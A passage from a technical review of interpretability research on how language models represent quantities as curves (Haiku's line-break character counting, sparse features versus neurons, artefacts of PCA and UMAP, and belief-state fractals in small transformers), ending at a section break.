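Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a passage wrapped at 50 characters, whose last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 9 with its space, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which takes up 4 with its space and fits. The model receives only token numbers, without character counts or a visible margin, so it has to count the characters in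 the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the newlines correctly with high probability at every width. The researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components.

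A linear probe had already predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, where an R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction. A linear probe can recover a value from a straight line or from a curve that advances steadily in some direction, so the high R² does not show that the count lies along a straight line. Probes trained to pick one of the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters. Neighbouring counts therefore overlap too heavily to leave obvious gaps in the curve like those between the seven weekdays.

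### Why the curve ripples

A curve that bends through about six dimensions is a compromise between storing 150 counts along a straight line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. On a line, spacing neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish them would make the vectors for large counts very long, and transformers rescale vectors in a way that discards much of that length. Perpendicular directions would separate the counts perfectly but take up far too much of the activation space.

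The bending has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to the rest. With few dimensions, the best approximation overshoots. An idealised circular version in five dimensions shows why:

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Each vector has length one, and the similarity (inner product) of the vectors for two values an angle Δ apart on the circle is (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5. It is 1 at Δ = 0, falls to 0 at 72° and to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises through 0 at 144° to 0.20 at 180°. Values on opposite sides of the circle are thus slightly similar, although the ideal similarity would be zero.

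Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound in the count averages, the probes and the learned features. The rebound grew stronger over the first few layers as the representation of the count sharpened, which this account predicts. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelling the others, and the points again formed a rippled curve. In three dimensions, the points settled into the shape of a baseball's seam, much like the curves Modell and colleagues found for colours and dates.

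Haiku builds the count curve from several attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that copy information from selected earlier positions. Each important head in the first layer attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. A token averages about four characters, so if a head attends to the newline for s tokens and then covers up to r more, its output moves from roughly 4s characters to 4(s + r), or from 16 to 48 for s = 4 and r = 8. The head also corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The output of one such head lies almost along a straight line. The outputs of five heads with different ranges add up to a curve that gives the count with an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads over two layers raises this to 0.97.

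### Comparing the count with the width

Newline tokens have a similar curve for line width, the number of characters between one newline and the next. Haiku compares the two quantities using attention. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to tokens whose keys have a large inner product with the query.

In the residual stream, a character count of 45 and a line width of 45 point in roughly the same direction. The weights of what Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head rotate the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths, and the same rotation lines up every count with a slightly larger width. If the offset were 5, the head would attend most strongly to a newline that ended a 50-character line when the current count was 45.

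In the five-dimensional formula, one matrix can do this by turning the first cosine–sine pair by δ and the second by 2δ, which changes θ to θ + δ. Many rippled curves have no matrix that slides them along themselves, but Haiku's count curve is close to the kind the formula describes. Cosine–sine components capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. If the count and the width were single numbers, a head's linear operations could only multiply them together, so the score would rise steadily with the count instead of peaking near the margin.

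Gurnee and colleagues examined three boundary heads in one layer. The first gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so it doesn't separate these counts well on its own. The sum of all three outputs separates the possible counts well because the other two heads have different offsets and vary most over other ranges. This sum traces a curve that lies mostly in a plane.

At about 90% of the model's depth, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Their sum therefore preserves both numbers, and a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. If both numbers lay in the same direction with the same sign, 8 characters remaining and a word of 9 would give the same total as 9 remaining and a word of 8, although only the second word fits. On real text, the boundary fitted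 to the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random position that needs a newline ranks above a random one that doesn't 91% of the time. Some errors come from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. The account is incomplete for words made of several tokens and for positions where several next words are plausible.

### Interventions and induced errors

To test whether Haiku uses the count curve, Gurnee and colleagues first zeroed the activation's components in the count subspace at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. The researchers then changed the count in the aluminum passage by subtracting the average for the true count, 42, from the activation at "called" and adding the average for another count. They adjusted the preceding token's activation to match and repeated the change in three neighbouring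 early layers. Making these changes only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Similar tests confirmed that Haiku uses the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to cause errors with ordinary text. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in the output of programs that compare versions of code, where it marks a place from which a line count might sensibly start. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the newline prediction failed. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried lowered the newline's probability moderately from its original 0.79. A few, mainly strings used in code such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it much more, and the size of the drop correlated with how much attention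 the string drew away. The correlation supports the proposed mechanism, because a string that was merely odd would not be expected to divert these heads.

### Repeating the study on open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers studied models they could download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and trained linear probes at every layer of seven models.

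| Model | Best layer | Probe R² at that layer | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of the models have a smooth, ordered curve, but the probes do best in later layers than in Haiku, and the curve needs only three components instead of six. GPT-2 has only a weak version, and no GPT-2 model predicted more than 20% of the newlines correctly. Size alone doesn't explain GPT-2's poor results, because Pythia 410M is much smaller than the largest GPT-2 and predicted 64% correctly. T-Tech suggests that training data and exposure to formatted text matter more. A higher probe R² doesn't necessarily mean better newline prediction. Pythia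 160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M, yet it predicted only 36% of the newlines.

T-Tech used a single line width, which limits the comparison. If every line is 150 characters wide, the character count and the number of characters remaining always add up to 150, so probing cannot show which of the two the model represents. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the fitted curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, or about one turn per line, so "helix" describes it only loosely.

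T-Tech's probes are also correlational, but Todd and colleagues tested cause and effect in Llama. Removing the three main components of the count averages at layer 5 sharply increased errors at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Training the model to match an ideal helix, with no reward for correct newlines, cut its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on newlines. As with months, copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only slightly, to 12.9. This is compatible with the Haiku result because Gurnee and colleagues replaced one count with a different count, while Todd and colleagues replaced a blurred version of a count with a sharper version of the same one. A model can depend on a curve even if the curve's blurriness isn't the main source of its errors.

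### Sparse features along the curve

Before fitting a curve, Gurnee and colleagues tried probes, but these early attempts failed because the researchers didn't know which quantities to look for or where. They made progress after using a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break Haiku's activations into 10 million learned features.

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

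f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where S penalises using many features or large strengths. The method assumes that an activation is a sum of a few directions, although the directions can together cover a curve.

Ten of Haiku's features respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the later features cover wider ranges. Two or three are active at a time, and combining them in varying proportions closely reproduces the average activations for all 150 counts, though the reconstructed curve has slight kinks near the features' own directions. Haiku's count can therefore be described accurately either as a position on a curve or as the strengths of ten overlapping features.

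The weekday ring shows why training favours such tiling. Four features, pointing both ways along the two axes of the plane, can rebuild any point on a ring of radius one, but their strengths add up to about 1.27 on average over the seven days. Seven features, one for each day, rebuild each day's point with a total strength of 1, so a penalty on total strength favours them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that tiling it with more features slightly reduced the loss. The paper warns that a large autoencoder might use its features for ever finer tiles and miss rarer concepts. Gurnee and colleagues saw no sign of this for the character count, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way.

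Features often tile a shape less neatly than this. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted the features needed to reconstruct each known curve or surface. They needed many more features than the dimension of the flat space containing the shape, because many features overlapped or repeated one another. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Neither kind alone would suggest that the years form a curve.

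Bhalla and colleagues also tested ways to find which features belong together. Grouping features by similar direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the features for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping features that tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, worked much better. It also revealed a shape the researchers had not been looking for, which represents how imprecise a scientific measurement is. They caution that features with mixed roles make the method unreliable.

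### The case for single neurons

Late in 2026 several researchers argued that learned features may be unnecessary, because the model's neurons are interpretable. A neuron here is a unit in a layer's MLP block, which processes each token position separately. It computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back into the stream. Earlier researchers had largely given up on neurons because many respond to several unrelated things.

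In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes much of this apparent muddle to weak tools and to neurons that pick up related jobs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

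*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output is consistent. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

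Neurons also appear to be sparse enough to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found them as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its groups of neurons ("experts") for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would be active in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 needed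 about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so an explanation may still be very long even if each neuron in it is readable.

### Order and distance

A list of readable units, whether features or neurons, can be accurate and still omit how the concepts they represent are arranged. If seven units are labeled "Monday" to "Sunday", a reader puts them in a circle because they know the calendar. The labels don't show whether the model treats Monday as closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, and the reader couldn't supply the order for an unfamiliar concept. That information may still be in the units' output vectors, or in which units are active together, but recovering it takes further analysis of the kind Bhalla and colleagues tried.

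A list of features can also make a simple operation look complicated. With ten features for the count and, say, ten for the width, describing a boundary head takes a table of 100 interactions. In terms of the curves, the same head can be described as a rotation with one offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity a "complexity tax", though they concede that the geometric description took much more of their time and was possible only because they could name the quantity and vary it. For the more semantic steps, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they relied on features alone.

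In the line-breaking study, a list of neurons would also leave out the attention heads that build the count curve and compare it with the width, because those heads contain no MLP neurons. Tigges and colleagues treat groups of neurons, directions and manifolds as units that might have been needed if single neurons had no identifiable roles. But in the line-breaking study the single features had clear roles, and the curve was still needed to explain simply how the heads compare the two counts.

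## Ruling out shapes produced by the data or the method

A smooth, well-ordered curve in a plot of activations can come from the plotting method or from the statistics of the training text. PCA produces smooth curves from random movement, UMAP can show gaps where the data is continuous, and word counts alone can arrange the months in a circle. Researchers understand all three effects well enough to check for them.

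### Smooth curves from random walks

Researchers usually plot a trajectory along its first two or three principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what such a plot looks like when the path is pure chance. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step. If the walk is long and has far more dimensions than steps, component k holds this share of the variance:

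ρₖ = 6 / (π²k²)

The first three shares are 61%, 15% and 7%, so a three-dimensional plot captures 83% of the variance. The participation ratio is 1/(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) = 2.5, even though the walk takes every step in a new direction. Someone who saw only these figures would probably conclude that the path lies near a two- or three-dimensional surface.

The plot also looks orderly, because at step t of n, the walk's coordinate along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first coordinate moves once from one end of its range to the other, while the second crosses its range and returns. Because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs give looping figures called Lissajous curves. The parabola turns halfway through the walk regardless of what happens there, so in a plot of a story, the turn could easily be mistaken for a change of belief.

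This happens because random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which makes the squared distance between two positions proportional to the number of steps between them. Positions close in time are therefore close in space, and slow waves summarise the path with the fewest components.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested the formula on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and it matched very closely. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they can vary in many more directions than the walk has steps. If the walk also has a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others are unchanged. They also studied walks that are pulled towards the centre because the position shrinks by a fraction α before each step. Such a walk behaves like a free one for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 50 steps for α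 = 0.01. After that it moves randomly over a sphere, and its variance is spread more evenly over the components.

Activations read at every token jump as the words change, so they may resemble a random walk with a strong pull. Activations averaged over several tokens will look more like a free random walk. Even a high-dimensional random walk has a participation ratio of only about 2.3 over seven consecutive points, so the seven-point estimates of Hosseini and colleagues should be compared with that baseline as well as with the maximum of 6.

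*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression, compared each trajectory with random walks built from the trajectory's own step sizes, shuffled and pointed in random directions. It counted the components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Trajectories from a model with 135 million parameters needed 13.1, against 14.7 for the matched walks, so most of their apparent simplicity is what chance would produce. Trajectories from Llama 3.1 8B needed 82.8, against 51.3 for the matched walks, so they differ from random walks by spreading over more directions.

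A single signal can also produce a spurious curve if different units respond to it at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own small time shift τ. A shifted signal is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), so PCA finds a second component that follows the slope of the first. Plotting the two components against each other gives a loop, although only one quantity has changed.

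Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, make the general point that such methods optimise particular statistical properties of the data, which need not lead to the right explanation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots how models changed during training and warns that turning points in such plots can be artefacts. It relies on one trend only because a separate measure, the models' error on unfamiliar inputs, showed the same trend.

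### Distances and gaps in UMAP plots

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018), links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points, usually in two dimensions, to keep linked points close together. It can flatten a rolled-up sheet, which PCA can't. But the same distance on the plot may correspond to a small difference in one place and a large one in another.

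Much of the evidence about UMAP's distortions comes from biology, where each point is a cell and the coordinates are the activity of its genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in the plot. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common, was above 0.7 for both UMAP and t-SNE, an older method of the same kind. At 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 cells. They also used a UMAP fitted on real cells to place uniformly random points, and the random points took on a structure like that of the cells.

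Chari and Pachter (2023) concluded that UMAP and t-SNE plots of single-cell data are counterproductive even for exploring the data. They arranged the cells in the outline of an elephant, which scored about as well as UMAP on two measures of distance and spread. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced this result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but objected that neither measure captures what the plots are good at. In UMAP and t-SNE plots, a cell's ten nearest neighbours indicated its type with over 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for two-component PCA. However, the plots recovered fewer than 40% of the exact neighbours. Lause and colleagues recommend using the plots to form hypotheses and then testing those in the original dimensions, which seems right for activations as well.

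Gaps need particular care because they determine whether the weekdays form a continuous ring or seven clumps. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) found that t-SNE tends to put images into separate clusters even when their content is ambiguous. Low perplexity, the setting for roughly how many neighbours count, tended to add spurious fractures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports suspected tearing by UMAP in the activations of a network that processes radio signals. The clusters became more compact but matched the physical conditions less well. A trajectory that crossed such a tear would seem to jump.

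Nonlinear embedding methods can also show structure that is not in the data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among their known artefacts. The textbook *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) warns that UMAP can find a manifold in noise, and repeats advice not to use it with fewer than 500 points. The seven weekday averages and Haiku's 150 averages for character counts both fall below that minimum.

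Links between neighbouring points can cause errors even when the data isn't plotted. Modell and colleagues estimated distances along a curve by adding up the lengths of these links. If the curve passes close to itself, one false link creates a short cut that makes two distant values look close. They say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

### A weekday circle from word counts

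Suppose the similarity of two weekdays in written text depends only on how many days apart they are. Say it is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for days one apart, 0.3 for two and 0.2 for three. In a seven-by-seven table of these similarities, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The principal components of word vectors with these similarities come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns of seven numbers that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table.

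Number the days j = 0 to 6, let θ = 360°/7, and try the pattern cos(jθ). Multiplying it by the table combines each day with the days m places before and after it, and for each such pair

cos((j + m)θ) + cos((j − m)θ) = 2 cos(mθ) cos(jθ)

Every entry is therefore cos(jθ) times the same number:

λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.6 cos θ + 0.3 cos 2θ + 0.2 cos 3θ) ≈ 1.25

The pattern sin(jθ) has the same eigenvalue, λ₁. Together the two patterns give day j coordinates proportional to (cos jθ, sin jθ), which places the seven days evenly around a circle in calendar order. Patterns that repeat two or three times a week have eigenvalues of only 0.44 and 0.20, respectively. PCA removes the constant pattern by subtracting the average, and the circle accounts for 66% of the remaining variance.

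The exact similarities matter little as long as they fall steadily with the distance between days. If days three apart were the most similar, the days could still form a ring, but in a different order. The derivation uses no language model or knowledge of the calendar.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a theory of word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. The theory starts from a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual frequencies. When the table has translation symmetry, meaning that each entry depends only on the distance between the words' values, such as the number of months between January and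 March, the embeddings are made of sines and cosines.

In English Wikipedia, the entries for months and for years fall roughly exponentially with distance Δ, as e^(−Δ/σ), so σ alone determines the relative sizes of the waves. The slow waves are the largest and give the overall circle or arc, and the faster ones add ripples. Because years don't repeat, they form an open, rippled curve instead of a loop.

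Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found the predicted curves for months and for the years from 1700 to 2020. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that the symmetry breaks down. The researchers found similar shapes for months and years in Gemma 2 2B. They also proved that a linear probe can read a date or a location from the first few waves, so word statistics alone would be enough for a date probe to succeed.

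They then removed the most obvious source of the circle by setting every month-to-month entry to the value for unrelated words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because they are also associated with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach". Ten seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So if a model trained without any sentences that mention two months still formed the circle, that would not show that it had inferred the order of the months independently.

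*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that explains why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

### Other accounts of the same shapes

Modell and colleagues start from the concept instead of the text. They assume that for nearby values of the concept, the cosine similarity of two representations falls smoothly with the squared distance between the values. They prove that length along the curve is then proportional to the distance between values. The theory doesn't specify this distance, so they tested candidates. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, equal spacing failed. Spacing by log(2019 − year) gave a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and measured distances (GPT-2 was released in 2019). On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart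 as 1900 and 1901. But they chose the log scale after equal spacing had failed on the same hundred years, so it still needs a test on new data.

The uneven spacing is evidence against strict translation symmetry in GPT-2, since the symmetry would make both gaps equal. The two theories also differ at short range. With Karkada and colleagues' exponential, the squared distance between two nearby years is proportional to the number of years between them, as in a random walk, so years four apart are only twice as distant as years one apart. The smooth curve that Modell and colleagues assume makes them four times as distant. Keeping only the slow waves smooths the curve and removes most of this conflict, which may be why Modell and colleagues generally needed a low-dimensional projection before distances matched a simple scale.

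Prieto and colleagues explain why a network would keep such a pattern instead of giving each word its own perpendicular direction. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in each chunk of Wikipedia text. With 1,000 dimensions, it arranged the months in a circle. Overlap between the directions of related words is useful at this size, because the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". As the number of dimensions grew, the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept their order for longer. Whether a network inherits a pattern from the text thus also depends on how tightly it has to compress.

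### Inherited shapes and use

An inherited shape can still be useful. Karkada and colleagues point out that language models use their representations of numbers for addition and of character counts for line breaks, whatever first produced the shapes. But *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) found that, during the training of the language model OLMo-2-7B, orderly shapes for numbers and months appeared well before the model could step through either sequence. Only interventions on a shape can establish whether a trained model uses it.

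Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergent Evolution* that similar patterns can differ greatly in how usable they are. Vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 contain waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and so do the raw frequencies of the numbers in text. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same data and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit. A transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older design, scored at chance, although its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

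A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. It places each number on a line at r + Bm, where r is the number's last digit and m is the number without that digit. With B = 0.001, 27 lies at 7.002, close to every other number ending in 7. With B = 1, the numbers 27, 36 and 45 all lie at 9, so nobody could recover their last digits from their positions. The averages for successive last digits are one apart in both cases, so a plot of averages would look equally orderly. This is another reason to examine individual activations.

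Fu and colleagues also retrained the transformer after replacing every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies. The waves barely changed, but probe accuracy fell to chance. The frequencies alone can therefore produce the waves, while the arrangement that probes can use depends on how numbers relate to the surrounding text.

Some shapes come from the task instead. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and showing each pair only once, so that no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, and a probe trained on some of the cities predicted the locations of the others with an R² of 0.98. Removing the map's coordinates from the city vectors cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those coordinates left it at 93%.

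Word statistics might even explain some movement along a shape. A story that mentions skis and frozen lakes moves the average of its word vectors towards December, with no inference about the date. A test that separates this effect from belief has to change the evidence while barely changing the words. Under the probabilities assumed for the post-office story, the correct belief in Sunday is 0.60 if the story says the office is shut and 0.02 if it says the office isn't shut. The average of the word vectors would hardly differ between the two versions.

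### Controls

Each control below excludes a particular explanation, and a study of a trajectory usually needs several.

- Shuffled text. Run the model on the same words in random order. If the movement stays the same, the choice of words explains it without the meaning of the sentences. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) instead shuffles fixed word vectors. This leaves the cloud of points and its principal components exactly as they were, so it can test claims about timing but not about shape.

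- Shuffled labels. Assign the days to the inputs at random and repeat the whole analysis, including any choice of layer or components. This excludes shapes that come from flexible fitting, since a spline will pass through any seven averages in any order. For trajectories, it is better to swap the labels of whole texts, because neighbouring activations are too alike to count as independent.

- Matched random walks. Keep the number and sizes of the steps and randomise their directions. This excludes smoothness and low dimension that come from accumulating steps. If the real path tends to return to a centre, the random one should too.

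- Unrelated concepts. Apply the same analysis to a concept that the text has no bearing on, as Bigelow and colleagues do in their study of stories. If its trajectory moves just as much, the movement reflects a general drift of the activations.

- Held-out data. Fit the shape on some texts and test it on others, leaving out whole values, such as certain years, where possible. This excludes overfitting. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 years and tested them on 60 others. When the number of components reached the number of training years, the error on the training years almost vanished, while the error on the others peaked.

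- A second method. Choose one with different weaknesses, so not t-SNE to confirm UMAP. This excludes artefacts of a single technique. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares circles, helices, ribbons and tori by Bayesian evidence, the probability of the data averaged over all the settings of a shape. A flexible shape therefore wins only if the data favour it enough to offset the many settings that fit badly.

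- An untrained model. Use the same design and tokenizer with random weights. This excludes shapes that come from the architecture or from how the tokenizer splits words. Gemma 2 2B reads digits separately, for example, so 1735 and 1835 produce similar activations partly because they share three tokens. An untrained model can't exclude inheritance from word statistics, because it has never seen any text. The right comparison for that is a set of word embeddings trained on similar text.

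## Checking the method where the correct belief can be computed

The controls above can rule out a false shape, but they can't show that movement along a real one matches the evidence. To check that, researchers need to know the correct belief. The 0.60 for Sunday in the post-office story came from invented probabilities, and nobody knows the true ones for ordinary text. So researchers generate the text themselves, using a process simple enough that Bayes' rule gives the exact belief after every symbol.

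### Hidden states and visible symbols

A hidden Markov process has a state that the observer can't see. At each step, the process emits a visible symbol, and then its state may change. The probabilities of each symbol and each next state depend only on the current state. An observer who knows these probabilities can use the symbols to calculate how likely each state is.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and each persists with probability 0.9. State A emits "x" with probability 0.8, state B emits it with probability 0.3, and otherwise both emit "y". Let b be the belief that the state about to emit is A. After an x, the belief about the next state is

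b′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × [0.8b / (0.8b + 0.3(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The rest allows for a change of state, since the next state is A if the current one is A and stays (0.9) or is B and switches (0.1). Starting from 0.50, the first x raises the probability that A emitted it to 0.73, and the possible switch lowers this to 0.68 for the next state. A second x raises it to 0.85, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.78. Each further x raises the belief by less, and it levels off at about 0.85 because there is always a chance that the state has just switched.

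The order of the symbols also affects the belief, which is 0.40 after an x followed by a y and 0.51 after a y followed by an x. An average of word vectors would be the same for both sequences.

A network trained only to predict the next symbol is never given the states, but tracking b helps it predict. The best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is x is 0.8b + 0.3(1 − b), which rises from 0.55 at the start to 0.69 after two x's.

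### The triangle of beliefs and the fractal inside it

A belief assigns a probability to each state, and these probabilities sum to one. With two states, every belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre gives each state a probability of one third. For n states, the shape has n − 1 dimensions and is called a simplex.

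The standard test case is a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols, a, b and c. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each state persists with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. If the three states start out equally likely, an "a" moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a "b" after that moves it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

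Repeated updates trace a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. After an "a", the probability of the first state is at least 0.37, whatever the belief was before. The update for "a" therefore squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, skewed triangle at the first corner, and the updates for "b" and "c" do the same at the other two. This leaves a hole in the middle, where all three probabilities are below 0.37. The next symbol squeezes the whole picture into a corner again, so each small triangle also gets a hole, and this repeats at ever smaller scales.

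In a LessWrong discussion, *Is it accurate to summarize the headline result as follows?*, Shai explained that they chose Mess3 because of this fractal pattern. A plain triangle might appear in a network for many reasons, but the prediction of an intricate fractal could easily have failed.

### Finding the fractal in a trained transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences. It had four layers, one attention head per layer, 64 numbers in each activation and a context of ten symbols. They then ran it on every possible input sequence, calculated the exact belief for each one, and fitted a linear probe to these beliefs by ordinary regression.

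When they plotted the probe's output for the final layer, the fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. They ran several controls:

- At earlier points in training the pattern was blurred or absent, and it sharpened as the network's predictions improved.
- A map fitted on 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A linear map from 64 dimensions therefore can't draw the fractal from unrelated activations.

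In Mess3, different beliefs give different predictions for the next symbol, so the triangle might represent only those predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, an observer who knows where each group of three begins gives the second bit equal odds of being 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But the observer's belief must still depend on the first bit, because the same second bit leads to opposite predictions for the third depending on whether the first was 0 or 1.

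This process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs. Distances between the beliefs read from the transformer matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the beliefs, because the regression was fitted to them, but a linear map can't separate two beliefs if their activations are the same. The regression failed on each layer alone and worked only on the activations of all layers joined together, so checking only the final layer would have wrongly suggested that the network didn't represent these beliefs.

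*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) later reported the same correspondence in a model's output. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned to predict a hidden Markov process. The entropy of its predictions, which measures their uncertainty, differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits over the 20 positions used in training, and stayed close to the exact value on sequences of length 30 and 50.

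Shai and colleagues say they did not test how the transformer updates its beliefs. They also mention that another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore tends to produce a linear representation even though the task doesn't require one.

### How attention bends the update

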